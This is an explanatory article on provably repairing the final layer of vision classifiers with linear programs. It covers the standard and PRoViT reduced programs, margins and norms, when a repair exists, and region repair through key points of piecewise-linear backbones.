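# Provable repair of the last layer of large vision models

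## What last-layer repair is and how it is judged

Last-layer repair corrects a trained image classifier, a neural network that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. The method changes only the numbers in the network's final layer. It comes with a proof that the corrected network gives the right label to every image its owner has listed. In principle, the proof can also cover infinitely many images, such as one photograph under every density of fog from none to thick.

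Nawas, Tao and Thakur describe a typical case in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*. A self-driving car uses a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, that is poor at recognising street signs and traffic lights in bad weather. Suppose the owner has gathered two hundred foggy photographs of street signs and wants the network to classify all of them correctly. Retraining it from scratch would cost too much, and it must still recognise the hundreds of other things it already can. For experiments, researchers take such pictures from ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with artificial fog, snow, frost and other disturbances added. ImageNet itself has 1,000 labels and is the usual benchmark for large classifiers.

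### Backbone and head

The method treats the classifier as two parts. The *backbone* is every layer except the last, and it turns an image into a *feature vector* v, a list of numbers. The *head* is the last layer. It holds a table of weights W, with one column for each label, and a list b of biases, one for each label. From these it computes

y = vW + b.

Each entry of y is a *logit*, the score of one label. It is the sum of every feature times the matching weight in that label's column, plus the label's bias. The label with the largest logit is the prediction. A head is small compared with the rest of the network, but it can still have many parameters. The vision transformer that Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues repair in *REPTRAN* (2026) works with vectors of 768 numbers, and a head that scores ImageNet's 1,000 labels from such vectors would have 768,000 weights and 1,000 biases.

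A convolutional network, such as ResNet152 or VGG19, produces v by passing small filters over the image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so wherever the edge lies. Its responses form a grid, or map. A nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, follows most convolutional layers. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Pooling shrinks the maps by keeping one number, the largest or the average, for each small neighbourhood. After many layers, each map entry depends on a large part of the image. ResNet152 then averages each of its last maps over all positions to produce v, while VGG19 passes its last maps through two fully connected layers. Both networks end in a linear layer, as Nawas and colleagues point out, so both have a head in the sense used here.

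A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and writes out the pixels of each patch as a vector. It adds one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch. A stack of encoder layers then updates all the vectors. In each layer, self-attention mixes into each vector some information from the others, in proportions it computes from the vectors themselves, and a small two-layer network transforms each vector separately. By the last encoder layer, the class token contains information from the whole image, and it is the vector v that the head turns into logits.

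In either architecture, a frozen backbone gives an image the same feature vector v before and after the repair, so the owner can compute v once for each foggy sign and then work with only the head.

### Point repair and region repair

The listed images with their correct labels form the *repair set*. A *point repair* is a new set of parameters with which the network labels every image in the repair set correctly. A repair method is "provable" if every network it returns meets this requirement, even if it sometimes returns none. Nawas and colleagues describe their own method as sound but not complete, meaning that it may fail to find a repaired network.

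*Region repair* applies the same requirement to every input in an infinite set. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) defines such a set as all weighted averages of a few given inputs, called its corners. In the fog example, from *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), the two corners are a clean image and its foggy version. The line between them contains an image for every intermediate amount of fog, and a region repair makes the network correct on the whole line. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur) uses a different region, which contains all images that differ from a given one by at most a fixed amount in each pixel. Testing a finite number of images cannot by itself establish a claim about either region, so region repair needs an argument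 about how the network behaves between the tested points.

### Drawdown and generalization

A head that labeled every image "street sign" would satisfy a repair set containing only street signs. To rule out such repairs, researchers use two numbers to measure a repair's effect on other images.

*Drawdown* is the accuracy lost on images that represent what the network already knew, none of which are in the repair set. *Generalization* is the accuracy gained on images that resemble the repair set but are not in it. Both are measured in percentage points. Suppose the owner of the foggy-sign network tests it on 10,000 ordinary photographs. It classifies 8,100 correctly before the repair and 8,040 after, so accuracy falls from 81.0% to 80.4% and drawdown is 0.6 points. The owner also tests it on 1,000 foggy signs that the repair never used. Correct answers rise from 200 to 650, so generalization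 is 45 points. A good repair has low drawdown and high generalization. Drawdown can be negative if the repair improves accuracy on the ordinary photographs.

Both figures are net changes, so a drawdown of 0.6 points on 10,000 photographs could mean 60 new errors, or 300 new errors and 240 accidental corrections. The difference matters to someone whose car relies on the network. The score on similar images also depends on how those images are chosen. Nawas and colleagues use different photographs with the same labels and kinds of weather as the repair set, so a high score gives little indication of how the network handles, say, signs at night.

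The guarantee covers the repair set or the region, but drawdown and generalization are only measured on samples. A method can keep the change to the weights as small as possible, in the hope that little else changes. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, argue that a minimal change is less likely to disturb behaviour that was acceptable before. The argument is reasonable but sets no limit on the damage, since even a slight change to a weight can change the predicted class of every image whose two highest logits nearly tie.

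### Retraining, fine-tuning and verification

An alternative to repair is to retrain the network with the foggy signs added to the original training set. Sotoudeh and Thakur object that training even a modest network can take days or weeks, and that the original data may be private, lost, or subject to rules that require a company to delete it. They add that the new network can differ from the old one in arbitrary ways and make new errors, and that retraining does not guarantee the added images will be classified correctly. Ishimoto and colleagues see the two methods as complementary, with retraining suited to an owner who wants better overall performance and has the time and data, and repair suited to fixing one particular kind of mistake.

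Fine-tuning takes less computation than retraining. It continues training from the existing parameters, by gradient descent, on the newly collected images alone. It is known to risk high drawdown, because nothing in the procedure preserves the network's earlier behaviour. Results also vary with settings such as the learning rate, so if an attempt fails, we can't tell whether another setting would have worked.

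Fine-tuning can count as provable repair when the repair set is finite, because anyone can run the fine-tuned network on the two hundred signs and check that it classifies them all correctly. Nawas and colleagues therefore treat fine-tuning as a provable method if it continues until every image in the set is right, though it might never stop. On a finite set, the advantage of a solver over gradient descent is in how it finds the new weights and what it can prove about the size of the change. Fine-tuning cannot provably repair a whole region, because it uses only finitely many inputs and cannot certify the rest.

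Repair is most closely related to verification. A verifier takes a fixed network and a property, such as "every image on this line gets the label street sign", and searches for an input that violates the property. It returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists. Goldberger and colleagues instead fix the inputs and search for a network that satisfies the property on them. The two methods can alternate, with the verifier supplying counterexamples and the repair correcting them until the verifier finds no more, but this loop is not guaranteed to end.

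### Why the last layer is special

A toy network from Goldberger and colleagues shows the difference between the layers. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, and two labels. On the input (3, 4), the hidden neurons produce the feature vector (0, 2), which the head maps to the logits −2 and 2, so the network predicts label 2. Suppose label 1 is correct.

Suppose we first change the head by adding an unknown p to the weight that links the second feature to the first logit, and an unknown q to the weight that links it to the second logit. The other two head weights make no difference here, because the first feature is zero. The logits become 2(−1 + p) and 2(1 + q), so label 1 wins exactly when p − q is greater than 2, which is a linear condition on the unknowns. More images and labels add more conditions of the same kind, and together they form a linear program, which standard solvers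 handle efficiently.

Now leave the head as it was and change the four weights of the hidden layer by unknown amounts r, s, t and u. The first logit becomes

ReLU(3r + 4s − 5) − ReLU(3t + 4u + 2),

and the second is the same expression with the opposite sign. Each ReLU either passes its argument on or returns zero, and which of these happens depends on the very numbers that the solver is looking for. There are four combinations to consider here, and the number can double with each further neuron. If the owner lets both layers change, the unknowns also multiply one another.

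Sotoudeh and Thakur state that repairing a single layer is NP-hard in general, as do Tao and colleagues. If so, no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Tao and colleagues cite Goldberger and colleagues for this claim, but that work contains the opposite reduction, from changing one layer to verification. This shows that repair is no harder than verification and leaves open whether it is as hard.

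Research on the complexity of training gives firmer evidence that repairing inner layers is hard in general. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that finding the best weights for a network of two ReLUs is NP-hard, even when some weights fit the data perfectly. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) also reports NP-hardness for a plain sum of two ReLUs, which has no weights to adjust after the hidden layer. An algorithm that could always repair a hidden layer to produce exact prescribed outputs for listed inputs would also solve the perfect-fit problem, so inner-layer repair in that general form is NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, and particular inner-layer repairs can be easy. A classifier also needs only the correct logit to be largest, which is a weaker requirement than an exact output.

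Freezing the backbone removes this difficulty for a finite repair set but not for a region, because one must still determine which feature vectors the backbone produces from infinitely many inputs. Even checking whether the existing parameters are right on a whole region is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, which in practice is as hard as NP-complete. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) studies the full repair question of whether some permitted change makes the network right on every input in the region. He proves upper bounds on its difficulty and conjectures that they are tight. Tao and Thakur avoid the exact problem by solving a stricter linear program instead. Every solution of that program is a valid repair, but it can exclude other valid repairs.

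### From 2020 to 2026

In 2020, Goldberger and colleagues used linear programming to repair the output layer as a special case. In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur extended linear programming to any single layer, and to regions of inputs, with a tool called PRDNN, which alters the network's architecture. APRNN, a 2023 tool by Tao and colleagues, keeps the architecture. PRoViT, which Nawas and colleagues presented in 2024, repairs the last layer of vision transformers using repair sets of thousands of images. Much of the later work edits other layers. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement*, correct the early, feature-extracting layers, and *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also recalibrates the feature extractor. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, edit the layer just before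 the head in text classifiers, because the head has little freedom with only two to five labels. They rely on a linear approximation and then check the result on the real network. Ishimoto and colleagues search for better weights inside vision transformers and offer no guarantee. Language-model agents have also begun to edit classifiers without proofs. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* that the agents in a benchmark by Ropinski and Kranz almost always chose to change the final layer.

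## Repairing a finite set of images by linear programming

### The standard program

The owner of the foggy-sign network runs the two hundred photographs through the backbone and stores their feature vectors. The owner must then find new weights W′ and biases b′ that make the head give every stored vector its correct label.

Take one photograph with feature vector v and correct label c. Under the new head, label i has the logit

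y′(i) = v · w′(i) + b′(i),

where w′(i) is the column of W′ for label i, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The head is right about this photograph when

y′(c) > y′(i) for every label i other than c.

These conditions are linear in the unknowns, as they were in the toy network. With 1,000 labels, each photograph contributes 999 of them. If any head satisfies all the conditions, many do, and the owner wants the one closest to the old head. The standard program, in the form Nawas and colleagues give it, is to minimize

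‖W′ − W‖ + ‖b′ − b‖

subject to the conditions from every image in the repair set. The double bars stand for a measure of size, either the *1-norm*, which adds up the absolute values of all the entries, or the *max-norm*, which is the largest absolute value among them.

Absolute values are not linear, but extra unknowns let the program express both norms with linear constraints. For the max-norm, the program has an unknown M, requires every change to lie between −M and M, and minimizes M. In the formula above, the weights and biases each have their own M. For the 1-norm, each entry has its own bound t, its change must lie between −t and t, and the program minimizes the sum of the t's. At the minimum, each t equals the absolute value of its change.

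The linear program for last-layer repair goes back to Goldberger and colleagues, who formulated it for the max-norm. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that auxiliary variables let a linear program encode both the max-norm and the 1-norm. Goldberger and colleagues had mistakenly believed that the absolute values in the 1-norm ruled out a linear program, so they used slower verification tools for that case.

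Sotoudeh and Thakur also prove that the solver returns the smallest change to the chosen layer that meets the conditions, and that if it finds the conditions contradictory, no change to that layer can meet them. Their proof is for their altered architecture, but the result also holds for an ordinary network when the repaired layer is a linear last layer, because the conditions are then exactly the requirements for a correct head.

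### Margins

The toy network of Goldberger and colleagues shows why the strict inequality needs care. Label 1 has the larger logit when p − q is greater than 2, where p and q are the changes to two weights in the head. Their linear program requires only that the first logit be at least as large as the second. Its smallest solution is p = 1 and q = −1, which makes both logits 0. Their definition lets the network resolve a tie either way, so it could still output label 2.

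Writing ">" in the program would not help. The largest change could then come as close to 1 as one likes without ever reaching it, so there would be no smallest repair for a solver to return. Linear programming in its standard form therefore allows only "at least", "at most" and "equal to". The remedy is to choose a small positive number γ, the *margin*, and to require

y′(c) ≥ y′(i) + γ.

In the toy network this gives p − q ≥ 2 + γ/2, and the smallest possible M is 1 + γ/4. A margin also allows for numerical error, since solvers satisfy each condition only up to a small tolerance. The owner can confirm the result by running the repaired network on the repair set.

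A margin never makes a solvable standard program unsolvable. If some head classifies every image correctly, multiplying all its weights and biases by a large enough number widens every gap beyond γ. However, the margin can affect how far the new head is from the old one.

Hsu and colleagues, who repair the layer before the head in text classifiers, write such margins explicitly and add two devices that would work equally well on a head. One is a *slack variable* for each image to be repaired, which lets its condition fall short by an amount that the objective penalizes. With slack, a solver can return a partial repair when a complete one is impossible, although the guarantee then covers only the images that the new head gets right. The other is a second list of images that must keep their present labels. The owner of the car could list a few thousand ordinary photographs, and the proof would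 cover them too, but the linear program would be larger.

### Which norm to minimize

The two norms lead to different repairs. Once one weight has changed by M, changing all the others by up to M does not increase the max-norm, so the solver tends to spread small changes over the whole table. Every change adds to the 1-norm, so it is smallest when only the weights attached to the largest features change.

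Goldberger and colleagues compared the norms on a small handwritten-digit classifier with 150 features and 10 labels. They had trained it to give secret labels to 100 odd images, called watermarks, so that a vendor could later recognise its own network. They then computed the smallest change to the head that would make the network give a watermark any label except the secret one, which is a looser form of repair. For one watermark they plotted, the max-norm solution changed almost all of the 1,500 weights, while the 1-norm solution changed only one.

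Removing one watermark lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 97% to an average of 87% with the max-norm and 94% with the 1-norm. The 1-norm results varied more, from 56% to 97% depending on the watermark, while the max-norm results stayed between 86% and 88%. This is possibly because a large change to one weight does much more harm to digits in which the matching feature is large than to those in which it is near zero. Removing more watermarks did more damage. Removing five at once left an average accuracy of 59% with the max-norm and 86% with the 1-norm, and removing all 100 with the max-norm left 5%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

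They also used the 1-norm when they alternated repair with verification on a network that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The first two repairs each changed one weight in the last layer, and the third changed two. The researchers stopped the run after several days, before the verifier had finished checking the third repaired network.

Tao and colleagues use an objective that penalizes changes to the network's outputs as well as its parameters, and combines the max-norm with a rescaled 1-norm. When only the head is repaired, the program stays linear because the new logits are linear in the unknowns.

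### PRoViT's reduced program

The standard linear program becomes very large on ImageNet. Nawas and colleagues shrink it by observing that raising the logit of the correct label is enough to correct a wrong prediction, so the columns for labels that never occur in the repair set can stay unchanged.

Let K be the set of labels that do occur in it. If the repair set holds only street signs and traffic lights, K has two members. PRoViT treats only the columns and biases of the labels in K as unknowns, and minimizes the change to those. For each image with correct label c, it imposes

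y′(c) > y′(k) for every other label k in K, and

y′(c) > m,

where m is the largest logit that the old head gave this image. The owner computes m in advance, so the second condition is as linear as the first. In practice both need a margin, as before.

To see that every solution is a valid repair, let c be the correct label of any image in the repair set, and let i be any other label. If i is in K, the first condition ensures that y′(c) is greater than y′(i). If i is not in K, the repair changes neither its column and bias nor the image's feature vector, so its logit stays the same. That logit is at most m, and the second condition ensures that y′(c) is greater than m. In both cases the correct label has the higher logit, so the repaired model classifies the image correctly.

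The proof uses m only for competing labels outside K, but Nawas and colleagues define m as the maximum over all labels, so their program is stricter than necessary. Suppose the old network mistook a foggy traffic light for a street sign. The program could correct this by lowering the street-sign logit, but it still requires the traffic-light logit to rise above the old street-sign logit. Even an image that the old network classified correctly must have its correct logit raised. They also remark that their program becomes the standard one when the repair set contains every label, but this is true only if m excludes the labels in K.

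The reduction in size is large. The table below compares the two programs for 2,000 images, a head with 768 features and 1,000 labels, and a repair set with four labels. Conditions are counted after replacing each logit by its formula, and the counts leave out the extra unknowns and conditions that encode the norm.

| | Standard program | Reduced program |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown weights and biases | 769,000 | 3,076 |
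| Conditions per image | 999 | 4 |
| Conditions in total | 1,998,000 | 8,000 |
| Nonzero coefficients, if no feature is zero | about 3.1 billion | about 11 million |

The last row shows why the standard program ran out of memory at a few hundred images when Nawas and colleagues tried it on ImageNet. Comparing two labels on one image takes 1,538 coefficients, which cover both labels' columns and biases, and few can be left out because feature vectors contain few zeros. The reduced program's advantage shrinks as K grows. With 400 labels in the repair set, it has 307,600 unknowns.

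Both programs can be solved in polynomial time, as Khachiyan's ellipsoid method showed for all linear programs in 1979. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this method is only *weakly* polynomial, because the bound on its number of arithmetic operations grows with the number of bits in the data. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, for which the bound depends only on the number of unknowns and conditions. Kalai (2026) lists it among the major advances in linear programming in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The algorithm answers a famous theoretical question but makes little difference to the size problem here, since any algorithm still has to read three billion coefficients.

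### What the restriction costs

Every solution of the reduced program also satisfies the standard one, so the reduced program can never find a smaller change. The change it finds may be larger, as in the following example without biases. Let v = (1, 2), and let three labels have the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The logits are 1, 2 and 3, so the network predicts the third label. Suppose the first label is correct.

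If only the first column may change, adding d and e to its two entries makes the first logit 1 + d + 2e. This must exceed 3, so d + 2e must exceed 2. If neither change is larger than M, d + 2e is at most 3M, so M must exceed 2/3.

If all the columns may change, the solver can raise the first logit and lower the third at the same time. Raising both weights in the first column by M raises the first logit to 1 + 3M, and lowering both weights in the third column by M lowers the third logit to 3 − 3M. The first logit exceeds the third once M is above 1/3. It is then also above the second logit, which is 2, so the second column can stay as it was. In this example, restricting which columns may change doubles the smallest possible change.

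In the 1-norm, the weight changes in this example must add up to more than 1 whether the solver raises the first logit, lowers the third, or does some of each. The smallest change that moves a logit by a given amount is to its weight on the second feature, which has the larger value. For any single misclassified image, raising only the correct logit takes no more total change than any other repair, because lowering a rival logit takes as much change as raising the correct one by the same amount, and raising the correct one closes the gap with every rival at once.

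With several images, the standard program can find a smaller change than the reduced program, even in the 1-norm. If fog makes the network mistake street signs, traffic lights and parking meters for window shades, the standard program can lower the window-shade column once, while the reduced program has to raise three columns. Lowering the window-shade column might make the network worse at recognizing real window shades, so the smaller change is not necessarily the better repair. On the repair sets that both programs could handle, Nawas and colleagues found almost no difference in drawdown or generalization.

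### When a repair exists

Whether any head can classify the repair set correctly depends only on the feature vectors and their labels, because the solver may replace all of the old weights.

A repair always exists if the images' feature vectors, each extended with a 1 to account for the bias, are *linearly independent*, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Some choice of weights and biases then produces any logits the owner prescribes, such as 1 for the correct label of each image and 0 for the rest. A vector with 768 features has 769 entries after the 1 is appended, so at most 769 images can meet this condition. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. PRoViT has repaired sets of 10,000 images, which is possible because correct classification depends only on the order of the logits, not on their exact values.

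A repair set whose images all have the same label is also always repairable, since a large enough bias makes that label win everywhere.

To see what can rule a repair out, take the features of all the images with one label and form every weighted average of them, with weights that are nonnegative and add up to 1. The result is their *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. If the hulls of two labels, say A and B, have a point in common, no head can be right on the whole repair set. The reason lies in the difference between the two logits,

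f(v) = y′(A) − y′(B),

which is a linear function of v plus a constant. The value of such a function at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its values at those points. A correct head makes f positive at every image labelled A, and so at every point of A's hull. It makes f negative throughout B's hull in the same way. At a common point f would have to be both.

The simplest case in which the linear program is infeasible is a pair of images with different labels but identical backbone features. It can also be infeasible when every image has different features. For example, with two features and four images, label A might be at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and label B at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both pairs have the midpoint (½, ½), so a linear last layer that classified all four images correctly would have to score A above B and B above A at that point, which is impossible.

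When the repair set has only two labels, this is the only obstacle, because some straight boundary separates any two hulls that do not touch. With three labels it is not. Put two images of label A at (1, 0) and (−2, −2), two of label B at (0, 1) and (2, 0), and two of label C at (−1, −1) and (0, 2). The hulls are three line segments, and no two of them meet. Write A(v), B(v) and C(v) for the logits at v. A correct head would have to satisfy, among other conditions,

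A(1, 0) > B(1, 0) and A(−2, −2) > C(−2, −2),

B(0, 1) > C(0, 1) and B(2, 0) > A(2, 0),

C(−1, −1) > A(−1, −1) and C(0, 2) > B(0, 2).

Suppose we double the left-hand inequality in each row and add all six. Label A then contributes 2A(1, 0) + A(−2, −2) to the left side of the sum and 2A(−1, −1) + A(2, 0) to the right. On each side, the points multiplied by their coefficients add up to (0, −2) and the coefficients add up to 3, so the two contributions are equal for any weights and bias. The terms for B and C cancel in the same way, leaving 0 > 0, so no head satisfies all six inequalities. Whenever a repair is impossible, some weighted sum of the conditions gives a contradiction like this one, which anyone can check by hand or machine.

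With few labels, as in the text classifiers of Hsu and colleagues, the head becomes overconstrained as the repair set grows. ImageNet's 1,000 labels help only if the repair set is spread over many of them, because extra labels do not make it easier to tell two given labels apart. That depends only on the difference between the two labels' columns and the difference between their biases, which together are 769 numbers for a vector of 768 features, however many other labels the head has.

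### Why the reduced program misses nothing

PRoViT's restriction adds no further obstacle, even though it fixes most of the head. Suppose the standard program has a solution. We can keep its columns and biases for the labels in K, restore the old ones for all other labels, and add one large constant a to every bias in K. This leaves the order of the labels in K unchanged, so each correct label still beats its rivals within K. It also raises the correct label's logit by a. Since the repair set is finite, some value of a lifts the correct logit above the old maximum on every image. Both sets of conditions then hold, with any margin the owner chooses.

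The reduced program is thus solvable exactly when the standard one is. Nawas and colleagues describe PRoViT as incomplete, which is correct for the network as a whole, because a repair set may be impossible to repair without also changing the backbone. When only the head can change, the linear program fails only if no repair exists or the computer runs out of time or memory.

The constant a can greatly reduce accuracy on other labels. Suppose a is 10, and the cat logit used to exceed the street-sign logit by 6 on an ordinary photograph of a cat. If the rest of the street-sign column has hardly changed, street sign now leads by 4. The same error can occur on any photograph whose label used to lead the labels in K by less than a. If K contains four labels, the repair cannot raise the logits of the other 996 to compensate.

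A solver that minimizes the 1-norm of the change won't add a large constant to the label's logit if a smaller change is enough. Raising the bias by 1 raises the logit by 1 on every image. Raising the weight on a feature by 1 has the same 1-norm, but it raises the logit by 3 on an image where the feature has the value 3 and doesn't affect images without that feature. Foggy signs with strong, distinctive features therefore tend to get a targeted repair. But the objective doesn't account for other images, such as those of cats. If the features of the foggy signs are weak, or similar to those of other images, the smallest change may be close to the harmful one, and only a test on other images will reveal it.

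### Fine-tuning the head, and combining the two methods

The reduced linear program is one of PRoViT's three variants. Another fine-tunes the head by gradient descent, without a solver. It keeps the backbone frozen and stops when the model classifies every image in the repair set correctly.

Fine-tuning a whole network may never correct every image in the repair set, but fine-tuning only the head will, in principle, do so whenever a repair exists. With fixed features, the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is a convex function of the head's weights and biases, so gradient descent over the full repair set with small enough steps brings the loss towards its lowest possible value. If some head classifies every image correctly, scaling up its weights and biases brings the total loss as close to zero as one likes. Each misclassified image adds at least log 2, about 0.69, to the total, so no errors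 remain once the total is below that. If no repair exists, fine-tuning runs until someone stops it, whereas solving the linear program shows that the constraints contradict each other.

Unlike the linear program, fine-tuning does not look for a small change or stay within K, because cross-entropy lowers the logits of all the wrong labels as well as raising the right one. It also keeps widening the gap between them after an image is correct, for as long as other images keep the process running. This may be why it tends to generalize better than the linear program in the ImageNet experiments, though with higher drawdown.

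The combined variant tries to get some of the benefits of both methods. It runs one iteration of fine-tuning on the head and checks the repair set. If the fine-tuned head classifies every image correctly, the variant returns it. Otherwise it solves the reduced linear program, starting from the fine-tuned head. The soundness proof still applies, since it doesn't assume anything about where the old head came from. However, the change is now minimal only relative to the fine-tuned head, so the total distance from the owner's original network can be much larger than necessary.

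The combination seems to work better for some kinds of network than others. Nawas and colleagues recommend it for vision transformers as a compromise between drawdown and generalization. Hsu and colleagues report that it does not work for text classifiers, where the solver's step systematically destroys the generalization gained from fine-tuning. However, they describe that step as a quadratic program, while PRoViT's is linear, so the two groups may have tested slightly different methods.

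## How a region of inputs becomes a set of features

The linear programs for a finite repair set start from a list of feature vectors. If the owner of the foggy-sign network wants it to be right at every density of fog, the line from the clean photograph to the foggy one contains infinitely many images, so their features can't all be listed. The head's output depends only on those features, so we must work out what shape they form and whether finitely many of them can represent the rest, as they can when the backbone is built from ReLUs.

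### Linear regions and key points

A ReLU network is *piecewise linear*, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many pieces, and on each piece the network computes a single linear function, possibly with a constant added. The divisions occur where a ReLU switches between on, when it passes its argument through, and off, when it returns zero. As long as no ReLU switches, the network is a chain of weighted sums, which is itself a weighted sum. The inputs that share one on/off pattern form a *linear region*. Each ReLU contributes one linear inequality that the region must satisfy, so the region is convex and has flat sides. Max-pooling divides the space further wherever a different entry becomes the largest, while convolutions and average pooling add no divisions. According to *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), nearly all the image classifiers supplied at the time with PyTorch,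 a standard software library, were piecewise linear.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) distinguishes six meanings of "linear region" in the literature, some based on the ReLUs' on/off patterns and others on the function that the network computes. One example in the paper, a network with two inputs and six ReLUs, has seven regions by the strictest count of patterns but only three by function. Region repair works with either kind, since merging neighbouring pieces that share a linear function only shortens the list of points to check.

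The exact method for region repair has four steps:

1. Cut the input region along the borders of the backbone's linear regions.
2. List the corners of all the resulting pieces. These are the *key points*.
3. Run the key points through the backbone and store their feature vectors.
4. Solve the linear program for the head as if the key points were an ordinary repair set.

A backbone with one input x and two features shows why the corners of the original region are not enough. Let the features be

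h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(1 − x),

and let the region be all x from 0 to 2. The second ReLU switches off at x = 1, so the method cuts the region there. As x goes from 0 to 1, the feature vector moves in a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). As x goes from 1 to 2, it moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0). The features of the region therefore form two segments that meet at (1, 0), and the key points are 0, 1 and 2.

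Suppose there are two labels, and call the correct logit minus the other one the correct label's *lead*. Let the old head give it the lead

0.6·h1 + 2·h2 − 1.

The lead is 1 at x = 0 and 0.2 at x = 2, so the network is right at both ends. But the lead is −0.4 at x = 1, and the network is wrong for every x between 5/7 and 5/3, which is almost half of the region.

If a new head gives the lead p·h1 + q·h2 + r, the linear program has one condition for each key point:

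q + r ≥ γ, p + r ≥ γ, and 2p + r ≥ γ.

Raising p from 0.6 to 1.1 is enough for a margin γ of 0.1. The lead is then 1 at x = 0, 0.1 at x = 1 and 1.2 at x = 2. It changes linearly between these points, so it never falls below 0.1.

### Why the key points settle the whole region

The same argument works for any piecewise-linear backbone. Let g be the backbone, P the input region, c the correct label and i any other label. Let f(v) be the score of c minus the score of i for feature vector v. As with finite repair sets, f preserves weighted averages because the head is linear.

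Take any input x in P. It lies in one of the pieces, and it is a weighted average of that piece's corners k(1), …, k(n), with nonnegative weights λ(1), …, λ(n) that add up to 1. The backbone is linear on the piece, so

g(x) = λ(1)·g(k(1)) + … + λ(n)·g(k(n)),

and therefore

f(g(x)) = λ(1)·f(g(k(1))) + … + λ(n)·f(g(k(n))).

If the lead is at least γ at every key point, the right-hand side is an average of numbers no smaller than γ, so the lead at x is also at least γ. Conversely, every key point belongs to P, so a head that has this margin on all of P also has it at the key points. So the solutions of the linear program are exactly the heads that are correct on the whole region with that margin. The smallest solution is the smallest such repair of the head, and if the program has no solution, no such head exists.

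This proof does not depend on the old head. The pieces and their corners depend only on the backbone, so the owner needs to compute them only once, even if the head changes. PRoViT's reduced program also works here, because every solution to it gives the right output at all the key points.

*When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of methods for certifying neural networks, describes the same reduction to corners for verification. A verifier can test each corner separately, but a repair needs one set of weights that satisfies the conditions at every corner.

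The conditions must also require the same thing at all the corners of a piece. This matters when a safety rule permits more than one label, as when a collision-avoidance network may give either of two instructions. A linear program cannot express "A or B", so Sotoudeh and Thakur require, at each key point, whichever permitted instruction had the higher score before the repair. Taken literally, this rule can allow a forbidden label between the corners. Suppose A and B are permitted and C is forbidden, and the logits of A, B and C are 1, −3 and 0 at one corner and −3, 1 and 0 at another. A permitted label has the highest logit at both corners, but halfway between them the logits are −1, −1 and 0, so the network chooses C. Choosing one permitted label for each piece and requiring it to have a higher logit than every forbidden label at all of that piece's corners prevents this.

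### Why PRDNN has two copies of the network

PRDNN, the 2021 tool by Sotoudeh and Thakur, uses key points to repair any single layer. The weights of an inner layer also determine where the ReLUs switch, so changing them can move the linear regions. In an example with one input and three hidden neurons, doubling one first-layer weight moves a border between linear regions from x = 1 to x = 0.5. Conditions imposed at the corners of the old regions then no longer guarantee how the network behaves throughout the new ones.

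PRDNN addresses this with a *decoupled network*, which has two copies of every layer. One copy keeps the old weights and is used only to determine which ReLUs are on for a given input. The other copy produces the output, and the solver changes one of its layers. In that copy, a ReLU passes on its argument, even a negative one, whenever the corresponding ReLU in the unchanged copy is on. The linear regions therefore do not move, and for any fixed input the output is a linear function of the weights in the changed layer.

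A decoupled network is no longer an ordinary network. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object that decoupling makes it discontinuous, so its output can jump at the border between two linear regions. Because of these possible jumps, PRDNN lists a corner shared by two pieces twice, once for each piece.

When the repaired layer is a linear head, the second copy has no effect. The change comes after the last ReLU, so every ReLU receives the same input in both copies. The decoupled network therefore computes exactly what the original network would compute with the new head, and the owner can delete the extra copy and keep the original architecture. The output also stays continuous, so a shared corner needs to be listed only once.

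### What one linear head cannot separate

If a linear head gives the correct label the highest score at every key point, it also does so at every weighted average of their feature vectors. These averages form the convex hull of the region's features and can include vectors that the backbone never produces. In the example with two segments, the features of the three key points are the corners of a triangle. A linear head that is correct on the two segments is correct on the whole triangle, even though no x between 0 and 2 has features in the triangle's interior.

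This limits what a change to the head can achieve. Suppose the network in the example has further inputs, and an image that is not on the line has the features (1, ½) and needs the other label. That point is on neither segment, but it is halfway between (0, 1) and (2, 0). The lead there is the average of the leads at x = 0 and x = 2, so it is positive whenever both of those are, and no head can classify both the whole region and this image correctly.

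The convex-hull condition for finite repair sets therefore also applies to regions. Changing the head alone can repair two regions that need different labels only if the convex hulls of their features are disjoint. If several regions need the same label, the condition applies to a single hull of all their features.

Each hull has finitely many corners, so the other results for finite repair sets apply here too. Disjoint hulls are also enough to guarantee that a repair exists when there are only two labels, but with three or more labels a repair can be impossible even if the hulls are disjoint.

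The owner can test whether two regions overlap by using a small linear program to search for a weighted average of one region's key-point features that equals a weighted average of the other's. If there is one, the backbone must change.

Whether a linear head can give inputs particular labels depends on the positions of their features, not the positions of the inputs themselves. In the example, the old head gives one label near both ends of the region and the other label in the middle. No linear function of x could do this, but the head can because the backbone bends the line at x = 1, which puts the features from the middle outside the convex hull of the features from the ends.

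### The number of pieces and corners

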